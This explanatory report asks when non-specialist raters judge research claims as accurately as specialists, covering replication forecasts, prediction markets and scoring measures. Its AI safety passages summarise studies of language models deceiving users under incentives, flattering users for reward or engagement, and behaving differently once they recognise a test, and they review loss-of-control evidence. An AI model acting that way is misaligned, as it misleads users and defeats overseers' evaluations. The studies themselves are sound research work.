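# When non-specialist raters can judge AI safety research claims as well as specialists

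## What it means to judge a research claim, and who counts as a specialist

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how people can prevent it. Many people who must act on its claims, such as regulators, funders and journalists, have never worked in the field. Researchers can test whether these people judge claims as accurately as those who have worked in it. Most of the evidence comes from other sciences, where researchers have asked people with more and less training to judge the same claims, then compared their answers with what turned out to be true.

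Safety claims come from several sources, including alignment research, interpretability research and developers' safety reports. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the opposite, misalignment, as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms". A typical alignment paper describes a training method and measures whether a model behaves better afterwards. Interpretability research examines what a model's internal components represent or do. It might claim, for instance, that a certain pattern of activity tracks whether a sentence is true. Developers also publish safety reports, often called "system cards", when they release a model. The AI company Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers capabilities, safeguards,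 honesty and a long assessment of alignment. Such reports mix measurements with judgements. For example, in its report on a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because recent incidents had left it less certain.

### One claim, five questions

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method halves deceptive answers in a language model, the kind of AI that produces text. The researchers put 100 questions to the model before the training and count 20 deceptive answers. They put another 100 to it afterwards and count 10. A reader who wonders whether to believe the claim has five separate things to settle:

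1. Do the data shown support the stated numbers?
2. Would the result replicate, that is, hold up in a new test with new data?
3. Does the measure capture deception?
4. Does the result carry over to other models?
5. Does it matter for safety?

Later sections ask who can answer each.

The arithmetic of the invented paper is right, but the counts are small. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from almost zero to 20 percentage points. Anyone who has taken a statistics course can calculate this interval from the four numbers. Researchers often don't. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reader should also ask whether the training caused the fall, since the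 second hundred questions may just have been easier. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers this question separately, under "internal validity", in a scheme otherwise similar to the first four questions above.

A correctly calculated result can still fail to replicate. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises SCORE, a large American programme that tested published social and behavioural science. Re-running the original analysis on the original data at least approximately reproduced the published result for 74% of 143 papers. New data supported the original finding for 49% of 164 papers. According to the Center for Open Science, the two properties are only modestly related, so a reader who confirms a paper's calculations learns rather little about whether its result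 will hold up.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call an output deceptive if it systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, and they point out that the same false sentence can have different origins. A model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong evidence behind it may lack the facts, may have been rewarded in training for agreeing with users, or may have an aim, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses the first possibility by counting a false statement as deceptive only after checking that the model knows what a customer is entitled to.

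A benchmark can also miss part of what it is supposed to measure. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for made-up content, but nine test for leaving out something relevant and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. So the invented training method might halve fabrications without reducing half-truths. Construct validity is how well a measure matches what it is supposed to measure, and specialists have no agreed standard for judging it here. When benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested.

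Whether the result carries over depends on the test conditions as well as the model. *DecepEval* (2026) compares nine leading models in neutral situations and in situations that give them an inducement to deceive. Inducements raised deception in every model, and some that looked honest in the neutral tests became so much more deceptive that the ranking reversed. A halving in one model under neutral conditions is therefore weak evidence about how a different model would behave when given an inducement to deceive.

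The importance of the result is the hardest to judge, because it depends on which deceptive answers remain and what they could lead to. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies that bear on whether people could lose control of AI systems. They judged the case "weakly plausible", which is their rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave none of the 19 a high mark for applying to real-world use. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. A reader can therefore accept every number in the deception paper and still not know how its result affects the risk of losing control.

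### Subject expertise, task expertise and access

From here on, "specialist" means someone who has published or worked on the topic of the claim. An interpretability researcher who has never studied deception, an epidemiologist and a member of the public are all non-specialists on the invented paper, though they have little else in common.

The specialist has subject expertise, which is knowledge of the topic. For the deception claim, this would include knowing that some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Task expertise is skill in evaluating any research, such as reading a confidence interval or noticing that a control group is missing. The epidemiologist may have more task expertise than many people who train language models.

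Experiments on "experts" often vary only one of the two kinds of expertise. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) compared undergraduates with a more experienced group, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers. The experienced group averaged 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research practice, and the undergraduates averaged 6.6. But neither group had worked on the subjects of the claims, which included pandemic humour in Italy, so the comparison is informative about task expertise but provides almost no evidence about specialists.

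Access to a model and its records is separate from expertise. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal states, and white-box access opens them fully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, logs and documentation, and notes that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. If the deception paper came from a company, a statistician on its staff who knows nothing about deception could open the logs and recount the answers, but a leading expert on deception who works elsewhere could not.

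The SCORE results suggest how much access can matter. When the original researchers had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when re-analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful researchers may also be more likely to share, so access may not explain the whole gap. Still, an experiment comparing company specialists with outside laypeople would confound differences in knowledge with differences in access.

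### Scoring the raters

There are several ways to score raters once it is known which claims are true. In an invented example, two raters each estimated the probability that each of four claims was true.

| Claim | Outcome | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | true | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | false | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | false | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Classification accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Rater A gets three of four right, or 75%. Rater B, who doubts every claim, gets 50%.

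AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the four possible pairs of one true and one false claim here, Rater A orders three correctly, for an AUC of 0.75, and Rater B orders all four correctly, for an AUC of 1. B is therefore the better adviser on which claims to check first, even though B's classification accuracy is no better than chance.

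The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Rater A's forecast of 0.9 for claim 1 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and A's forecast of 0.7 for claim 3, which is false, scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Averaged over the four claims, A scores 0.175 and B about 0.19.

These measures can also give different results in real data. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) tested two ways of collecting forecasts against 37 replications. The first used surveys and a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. The second used structured elicitation, in which people estimated privately, discussed their reasons and estimated again. Both had a median AUC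 of 0.76, but classification accuracy was 73% for the first and 68% for the second.

An accuracy figure also means little without the base rate, the share of claims in the set that are true. In the COVID-19 study, 19 of the 29 claims with a usable test replicated, so a rater who answered "will replicate" every time would have been right 65.5% of the time. After discussion, the experienced raters averaged 61% and the beginners 69%. Both groups beat the 50% expected from coin flips, but the experienced raters did worse than the constant answer would have, and the beginners did only slightly better.

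Marcoci and colleagues also scored each forecast as one minus its absolute distance from the outcome, and the groups averaged 0.57 and 0.58. Someone who declared all 29 claims certain to replicate would have scored 0.655. The Brier score, where lower is better, is harder to game this way. The same forecasts would have scored 0.345, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 for every claim.

The base rate also depends on the criterion for replication. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) found that 55.1% of 274 claims replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. When they applied thirteen criteria to the papers, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A rater who always said yes would therefore do poorly under some criteria and well under others. AUC avoids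 this problem because a rater who gives every claim the same probability scores 0.5 whatever the base rate.

### Agreement with specialists as a substitute for outcomes

Often there is no outcome to score judgments against. For example, no experiment can settle whether a test "really" captures deception. When competent people may disagree about the right answer, researchers tend to measure whether non-specialists agree with specialists. This is a weaker test than scoring against outcomes, for two reasons.

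Specialists disagree with one another. In the benchmark survey by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed papers in their own areas, and pairs of them independently coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. A non-specialist who differs from a specialist on a quarter of such questions may do no worse than a second specialist would.

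Judgements can also agree without being accurate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes automated systems built to predict experts' assessments. The systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. Similarly, in the COVID-19 study, the experienced raters' forecasts tracked prices in a separate prediction market much more closely than the beginners' did (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.35), but they were no more accurate.

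### When two groups count as equally good

Comparisons of specialists and non-specialists often find "no significant difference". This can mean that the groups are about equal, but it can just as well mean that the study was too small or too noisy to tell. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reading such a result as a tie one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

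Suppose specialists and non-specialists each make 100 independent judgements, and the specialists get 70 right and the non-specialists 66. The difference is far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the specialists' lead runs from −9 to +17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for specialists or a sizeable one for non-specialists.

An equivalence test assumes that the groups differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, say 5 points either way. They then run two one-sided tests, the first against the hypothesis that specialists are better by at least 5 points and the second against the hypothesis that they are worse by at least 5. If both hypotheses are rejected, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5% level, this means checking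 whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. In the example, that interval runs from −7 to +15, so the test does not show equivalence. With 2,000 judgements per group and accuracies of 70% and 69%, it would run from −1.4 to +3.4, and the test would show equivalence. If the only concern is that non-specialists might be worse, the first test is enough.

Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the confidence interval, because otherwise they can pick a margin that fits around it. A narrow margin also requires a large sample. Even if both groups were equally accurate, at around 70%, a study would need roughly 1,440 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 5 percentage points, according to the formula in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017).

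Marcoci and colleagues ran equivalence tests with a margin of 0.05 on their closeness score. For individual raters after discussion, the 95% interval for the difference was −0.028 to 0.044, which is within the margin. For groups of raters, it was −0.087 to 0.047, which extends beyond the margin, as would a 90% interval. The paper reports equivalence in both cases, but the intervals support it only for individual raters. Recruiting more raters would have helped only to a limited extent because the study had just 29 claims. If one replication had by chance gone the other way, a rater's accuracy would have shifted by more than 3 percentage points, over half of a 5-point margin.

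## Predicting whether a published finding will replicate

Forecasts of replication are among the easiest judgements of research to score, because a new test eventually shows whether they were right. Researchers have collected such forecasts from professors, graduate students, undergraduates and online workers, almost always about social and behavioural science.

### How raters make a forecast

Forecasters need a precise question. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict whether classic experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. A replication succeeded if it found an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Forecasters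 were told that each replication would have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. They could read the original article, the replicators' plan and a short summary.

The simplest method is a survey. Each forecaster privately enters a probability for each study, and the organisers average the answers.

Chandrashekar and colleagues gave people who had finished the survey $50 each to trade in a prediction market over two weeks. A contract on a study paid out if the study replicated, so someone who thought it had a 75% chance of replicating would have reason to buy at 60 cents on the dollar and sell at 80. The final price served as the group's estimate of the study's chance of replicating.

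Markets like this often have few traders, so software stands ready to trade at any time and adjusts the price after each purchase. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, used a common formula for this, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought *y* contracts on "will replicate" and *n* on "will not replicate", a "will replicate" contract that pays $1 has the price

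e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where *b* is a constant that sets how much money it takes to move the price. With *b* = 100 and no trades yet, the price is $0.50. Someone who buys 50 "will replicate" contracts pays about $28 in total and pushes the price to $0.62. They get $50 if the study replicates and nothing if it fails. A trader has reason to keep buying until the price reaches their own probability, so people who strongly disagree with the price can put more money behind their view. A survey average gives everyone the same weight.

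Structured elicitation adds discussion. The usual version is the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Marcoci and colleagues used it in their COVID-19 study with groups of four to six people, who worked online and anonymously:

1. Each rater reads a summary of the claim, its main statistics and the abstract, and can open the full paper.
2. The rater privately enters the lowest plausible probability of replication, then the highest, then a best estimate, and writes down reasons.
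3. The platform shows the group everyone's estimates and reasons without names, and the members discuss them by text.
4. Each rater privately enters a second set of estimates.
5. The organisers combine these into one probability.

Asking for the low and high figures first makes raters think of reasons on both sides, and the private first round has them commit to a view before they hear anyone else's. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains judgements collected this way on 4,000 published claims.

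So far the choice of forecasting method has mattered little. In the study by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the survey and the market each put 18 of 28 studies (64%) on the correct side of 50%, and their forecasts correlated at 0.82, though the market's average error was somewhat smaller. In the much larger SCORE programme, markets and structured groups had the same median AUC.

### Laypeople and the people who write their summaries

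For *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Just over half were first-year students at the University of Amsterdam, about a third were online workers, and the rest were recruited through social media. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, none of them had heard of the Many Labs replication project, so they probably didn't already know the results.

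In one group, 123 people read a short, plain description of each study and predicted whether it would replicate. They were right 59% of the time. The other 110 people also saw how strong the original evidence was, and they were right 67% of the time. They were given a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real effect than no effect, and a verbal label, such as "moderate evidence" for a Bayes factor of 4.6.

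The base rate for the 27 findings was 52%. Laypeople were 59% accurate when they saw only descriptions of the findings, and 67% accurate when they also saw information about the evidence. Those who saw only a description had little to go on except whether the finding sounded plausible, but this helped somewhat. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes a passage in which Hoogeveen and colleagues conclude that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate.

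Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, used extracts from 89 published psychology papers instead of the descriptions. Each extract consisted of the title, the abstract and the account of one experiment. They recruited 405 online workers, and about 50 read each extract. The workers seem to have made an effort, since 92% of their answers to a question about the number of participants were correct and they largely agreed on which sentence stated the main finding.

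The workers' forecasts still did not predict which studies would replicate. The average forecast was above 50% for each of the 89 studies, but only 36 replicated, so classification accuracy was 40%. The correlation between the average forecasts and the outcomes was −0.18, which is in the wrong direction but not statistically significant.

Workers' forecasts were less accurate when they understood the abstract, or felt they did. When they said the main findings were very clear to them, they put the chance of replication at 74% on average, but only 32% of the studies replicated. Their average forecast fell to 61% when they said they had no idea what the study had found, and 52% of those studies replicated. They apparently assumed that readable papers were reliable.

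The missing summaries may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. Wang and colleagues point out that their 89 studies were harder to predict. Researchers surveyed about studies from the same replication project classified only 58% correctly, compared with 86% and 67% for the two projects that supplied Hoogeveen's findings. The Amsterdam students may also have been better at reading psychology than the average online worker. Wang and colleagues cut the results section from each extract because it was too technical, so the workers never saw how strong the evidence was, and their 40% accuracy is better compared with Hoogeveen's 59% than with the 67%. The low replication rate explains much of the workers' poor accuracy, since raters who expect studies to replicate are often wrong when most don't. But it can't explain why the workers failed to rank the studies by how likely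 they were to replicate.

Specialists or other trained people had done a lot of work before Hoogeveen's laypeople gave an answer. They had read each paper, picked out the key finding, worked out how the researchers had measured it and put all this into everyday language. For the more accurate group, they had also calculated the strength of the evidence and described it in words.

The beginners in the COVID-19 study had similar help. For each paper, a coder chose one statistically significant result from the abstract, traced it through the text and recorded the method and, where available, the sample size, p-value and effect size. A second person checked the record. A journalist who reads a paper without this help is closer to Wang's workers. Preparing the material clearly takes expertise in the task, but none of these experiments tested whether it also takes expertise in the subject.

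### How far the original p-value goes

The strength of the original evidence is a good guide to replication, even without human judgement. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers had forecast whether 103 findings would replicate. Findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those reported as significant with a p-value above 0.005.

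A finding with a lower p-value is generally more likely to replicate. If the original estimate is exactly right and someone repeats the study with the same sample size, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 50% chance of being significant again, because the new estimate is as likely to fall below the old one as above it. For a p-value of 0.001, the chance is about 91%. Replicators usually use larger samples, which raises these chances. But journals favour significant results, so a published finding that only just reached significance is more likely to be a lucky overestimate.

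In the pooled data, this single cut-off had a correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 for market prices. The traders seem to have had a little information beyond the p-value. In the COVID-19 study, the traders added no detectable information. A separate team ran a market on the same claims and set each opening price from the p-value alone, at 0.80 for values up to 0.001, 0.40 for values up to 0.01 and 0.30 for anything higher. The opening prices classified 76% of the 29 claims correctly, compared with 69% for the closing prices, after an average of 16 people per claim had taken part. That is a difference of two claims, which is too small to show that trading made the predictions worse.

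*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) also compares a statistical estimate of each finding's chance of replicating with the market prices that Gordon and colleagues compiled, and describes both as highly predictive.

Forecasters have done badly where there was no original p-value. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola and colleagues (2021) collected forecasts from 39 people on 22 hypotheses in Next Generation Social Science, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. The programme tested whether established theories held in new settings, so there were no earlier results. The surveys and the markets both got 50% right. Viganola and colleagues name the missing p-value as an important difference from earlier projects, but also note that they had few hypotheses and forecasters, and that the tests used a different kind of statistics.

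A non-specialist who knows where in a paper to look can find much of the information that helps predict whether a finding will replicate. But the paper has to report that information, and most of the AI benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed do not use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Beginners against experienced raters

Hoogeveen and Wang tested laypeople only. Marcoci and colleagues had two groups judge the same claims using the same procedure, and predicted that the more experienced group would do better. The 98 members of that group had all taken part in an earlier, similar exercise, and 25 of them had doctorates. The 88 beginners were undergraduates at one American university, participating for course credit. The claims came from 100 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Replicators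 tested 35 of the claims, and the main analysis uses the 29 replications with adequate samples.

After discussion, individuals' predictions in the two groups were equally close to the outcomes, according to the equivalence test. Which group had higher classification accuracy depends on what one counts.

| Share of claims classified correctly | Beginners | Experienced | Always answering "will replicate" |
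|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, before discussion | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Individuals, after discussion | 69% | 61% | 66% |
| Groups, before discussion | 59% | 69% | 66% |
| Groups, after discussion | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Groups, after discussion, newly collected data only | 63% | 72% | 69% |
| Groups, after discussion, existing data only | 69% | 54% | 62% |

The beginners' 8-point lead among individuals after discussion was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but not when Marcoci and colleagues kept only the 24 replications that met a stricter standard of statistical power. The lead may also mostly reflect the beginners' greater optimism. Across all 100 claims, they gave an average probability of 64% after discussion, while experienced raters gave 59%. When about two thirds of the claims replicate, a more optimistic rater will give a probability on the correct side of 50% more often, even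 if they are no better at telling which claims will replicate.

Neither group was very good at telling which claims would replicate. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced raters. With 29 claims, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.2 to 0.5 and from −0.1 to 0.6, so either group may have had no ability to do this, or a fair amount. When Marcoci and colleagues repeated the analysis in their supplement with all 35 replications, including six with weaker samples, neither group did significantly better than chance.

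This limits what the equivalence result can show, because two groups that can barely do a task will get similar scores whatever the difference in their training. A better test of whether experience helps would use claims that at least some people can predict well.

The replications on newly collected data matched what the raters had been asked to imagine, which was independent researchers repeating the study. On these, the experienced groups led by 72% to 63%, both before and after discussion. That lead rests on 16 claims, however, and nobody predicted it in advance. The other replications used existing datasets, sometimes from different places or periods, so they may have tested whether a finding generalises as much as whether it holds up. Marcoci and colleagues add that behaviour changed as the pandemic went on, so a claim about social distancing could have been true in April 2020 and still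 fail later.

Within the sample, however, task expertise did not seem to improve accuracy. People who did better on the quiz about statistics and research practice were not more accurate. The correlation between quiz score and classification accuracy was 0.08 before discussion and −0.01 after it. Experience with preregistration or with research about research made no difference either.

These results concern task expertise, since neither group had worked on the topics of the claims. In the study's preprint, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) suggested that expertise "may not be required" for assessing some findings. In the published paper they are more cautious about subject expertise, writing that more research is needed on who the right experts are.

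### The record of researchers and specialists

In the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, markets classified 73% of the 103 findings correctly and survey averages 66%. Markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points and surveys by 12. Later results are similar or a little worse. Chandrashekar and colleagues report 64% accuracy, compared with 57% for always answering yes. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.48 between survey forecasts and the outcomes of 26 replications, compared with 0.56 in the pooled data.

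Hoogeveen's laypeople were 67% accurate and the researchers 66%, but the two figures come from different sets of findings. On the two projects from which Hoogeveen took her findings, the averages of researchers' survey forecasts classified 86% and 67% correctly. This suggests the researchers were ahead, although an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than the single answers behind the laypeople's figure. The evidence is consistent with researchers having a moderate advantage over laypeople who have good summaries.

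Few of these researchers were specialists in the sense used here, although they are often called experts. Marcoci and colleagues write that earlier projects generally counted someone as an expert if they had a PhD in a related field or were studying for one. The economics project recruited through a mailing list and the editorial boards of leading journals, and many of its forecasters were graduate students.

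Chakravorti and colleagues had researchers trade on claims from their own discipline. They ran markets with only human traders in economics, sociology and psychology. Judged by closing prices, these markets were correct on 9 of 15 claims, compared with 8 for always predicting replication.

The forecasters with the strongest claim to be specialists did worst. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman chose cancer researchers who had published similar papers and asked them to predict the replications of five studies in mice. The researchers had written an average of 90 papers each, according to Marcoci and colleagues. In 30% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the replication would find a significant effect in the same direction as the original.

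None of the five mouse studies replicated, so the low figure means that most of these specialists wrongly expected success. Someone who distrusted every study would have scored 100% without knowing any biology. The result is good evidence that specialists can be overconfident about their own field, but it doesn't show whether they can tell stronger studies from weaker ones, because every study in the set failed to replicate. Non-specialists might have been just as optimistic, but no one asked them about the same five studies.

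### SCORE and the automated forecasters

The SCORE programme collected human forecasts on a far larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* covers 3,000 papers, though only 37 independent replications were available to check the forecasts. The median AUC was 0.76, with a range of 0.72 to 0.82 for markets and 0.68 to 0.81 for structured groups, depending on the analysis. Forecasts this good are useful for deciding which claims to check first, but they are a poor substitute for checking, since the forecasts for about three in ten findings were on the wrong side of 50%.

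Three other SCORE teams built the automated systems that Rajtmajer and colleagues describe, which could not pick out the claims that replicated. The teams were led from Pennsylvania State University, the company TwoSix Technologies and the University of Southern California.

The markets run by Chakravorti and colleagues illustrate such a failure. They trained trading programs on 402 past replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, its authors and where it appeared. They then let the programs trade on 30 new claims. The programs priced every claim between 0.61 and 0.76, which amounts to predicting that all 30 would replicate, and this was correct for 17. When researchers traded alongside the programs, the combined markets were correct for 16. Chakravorti and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the average error, which was smaller in the combined markets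 in four of six fields. Five claims per field are too few for either measure to show whether adding researchers helped.

Automated forecasts have since improved. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, in which teams used automated methods to estimate each claim's probability of replicating. Ten teams entered the first round, which had 132 claims, and none beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from answering 0.5 every time. The organisers then released those outcomes for training. In the second round, which had 130 new claims, all 15 teams beat 0.25 with their best model. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The median AUC is still below the SCORE forecasters' 0.76, but their figure comes from a different and much smaller set of claims.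 The organisers judge that the best models now match or exceed earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

The third round, in 2026, moved to health behaviour research. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 15 teams made predictions and that replicators completed tests of 41 of the claims. Only eight teams beat 0.25. The models' ratings were still somewhat informative: 61% of the claims they rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. In the second round, the figures were 78% and 33%.

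The larger problem seems to have been calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the actual replication rates. A forecaster who gives every claim the same probability *c*, when a share *r* of the claims replicates, gets a Brier score of

r(1 − r) + (c − r)²

About 55% of claims had replicated in the second round, but only 46% did in the third. A team that knew only the earlier rate and answered 0.55 throughout would have scored about 0.256, slightly worse than the baseline. That score is the sum of a term for how uncertain the outcomes are and a penalty for having the wrong base rate. The organisers suspect that some teams anchored on the old rate. Many of the most confident predictions were also wrong, and the Brier score penalises confident errors heavily. With 41 claims, chance may account for part of the decline.

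Human forecasters have the same difficulty when they move to an unfamiliar field. Wang's online workers expected about 69% of the psychology studies to replicate, and 40% did. The cancer researchers misjudged how often findings hold up even in their own field. A record of past replications would have helped to correct both errors, and non-specialists can use such a record.

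## Predicting the result of an experiment not yet seen

Someone forecasting a replication can use the published result, and its p-value alone is a fair guide. A new experiment has no such result. Viganola's forecasters had to predict without one, and they got only half their hypotheses right even though they had only two answers to choose from. Forecasters of a new experiment often have to predict how large an effect will be, or which of several treatments will work best.

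### Sizes and orders

A forecaster can be badly wrong about the size of every result and still rank the results correctly. Suppose researchers plan to train a language model in four different ways and count its deceptive answers to 100 questions each time. Two raters predict the counts.

| Training method | Actual count | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 13 |
| 2 | 11 | 30 | 14 |
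| 3 | 14 | 38 | 12 |
| 4 | 18 | 45 | 15 |

Rater C overestimates by almost 22 answers on average but ranks the four methods correctly. Rater D is off by only about 3 answers on average but expects method 3 to work best, when it comes third.

Researchers usually score an order with a rank correlation. For *n* items, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an item's predicted place and its actual place. A perfect order scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and a reversed one scores −1. Rater C scores 1. Rater D puts methods 1 and 2 one place too low and method 3 two places too high, so Σd² is 6 and the score is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

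C's predictions are more useful for picking the best method, but D's are more useful for judging whether the count will stay below 20, because C would wrongly reject all four methods.

### Academics, students and online workers

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists DellaVigna and Pope compared several groups of forecasters on both measures. Nearly 10,000 online workers had pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each of the experiment's 18 versions had about 550 workers, and the instructions differed by little more than a paragraph. Some workers earned a bonus for every 100 points. Others earned money for the Red Cross, had to wait weeks for their bonus, or only read that many earlier participants had scored over 2,000.

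The forecasters saw the average scores for three versions: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents. They then predicted the average score for each of the other 15. The academics mostly worked in behavioural economics, other branches of economics or psychology, and 208 of the 314 invited gave a full set of forecasts. The undergraduates had all taken at least an introductory economics class. In the 2016 working paper, DellaVigna and Pope give these results:

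| Forecasters | Average error of an individual (points) | Rank correlation of an individual | Error of the group's averaged forecast (points) | Rank correlation of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 0.42 | 93 | 0.83 |
| 147 economics PhD students | 171 | 0.48 | 92 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 0.45 | 88 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 0.37 | 101 | 0.71 |
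| 762 online workers | 272 | 0.42 | 147 | 0.95 |

Individual academics predicted the size of the results much better than individual online workers, but they were no better at predicting the order of the 15 versions. The workers' averaged forecast ranked the versions almost perfectly. The larger number of workers doesn't explain this, since random groups of 20 workers still had an average rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for groups of 20 academics.

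The academics' score predictions were also less impressive than their lead suggests. Predicting 1,908, the mean of the three known scores, all 15 times would have given an average error of 129 points, well below the average academic's 169. The average online worker's error was larger than the 225 points that random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200 would have given.

DellaVigna and Pope explain the difference between sizes and orders with a simple model, in which a forecast has four parts:

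forecast = true result + shared error + personal offset + noise

Shared error is a mistake about one version that forecasters have in common. A personal offset is one forecaster's tendency to predict too high or too low for every version, and noise is whatever error remains. An offset makes all of that forecaster's predicted scores wrong, but it cancels out when the forecaster compares two versions. Even after seeing the three known results, a quarter of the online workers predicted scores that were at least 200 points too low on average, while almost no academics did.

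The model may also explain why the workers' averaged ranking was better than the academics'. Averaging removes most of the noise but none of the shared error, and when DellaVigna and Pope fitted the model to their data, the shared errors were larger among academics. They suggest that such errors could come from a common misreading of the literature. For example, workers offered a 50% chance of winning 2 cents scored 81 points more than those offered a 1% chance of winning $1. The academics had expected the 1% chance to motivate people more, consistent with a well-known theory that people give small chances too much weight.

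### Rank, reputation and work on the topic

DellaVigna and Pope also tested specialists, in almost the same sense as this report uses the word. They recorded whether each academic had written a paper on the subject of each version. Someone who had published on impatience, for instance, counted as a specialist on the delayed bonuses but not on the gifts to charity. They could then compare each academic's forecasts inside and outside their own subject.

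The academics' errors were about 9 points larger on their own subjects, a difference that could easily be chance. The data rule out an improvement on their own subjects of more than about 8 points (5% of the average error), which is much stronger evidence than "no significant difference" alone.

Seniority didn't help either. Full professors' errors were about 16 points larger than assistant professors', and academics with more citations did slightly worse, but neither pattern was statistically significant once the analysis included all these measures together. Academics' field and their experience of running studies with online workers made little difference. The academics had predicted that the 15 most cited among them would be more accurate than the rest and that PhD students would be less accurate.

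A single trial forecast was more informative than any of these credentials. One of the 15 versions paid 4 cents per 100 points. Since the score was 2,029 at 1 cent and 2,175 at 10 cents, a sensible forecast for 4 cents lies between them, and any forecast in that range would miss the true score of 2,132 by at most 103 points. The academics missed by 88 on average and the online workers by 265, so many of the workers can't have used the two scores they were shown.

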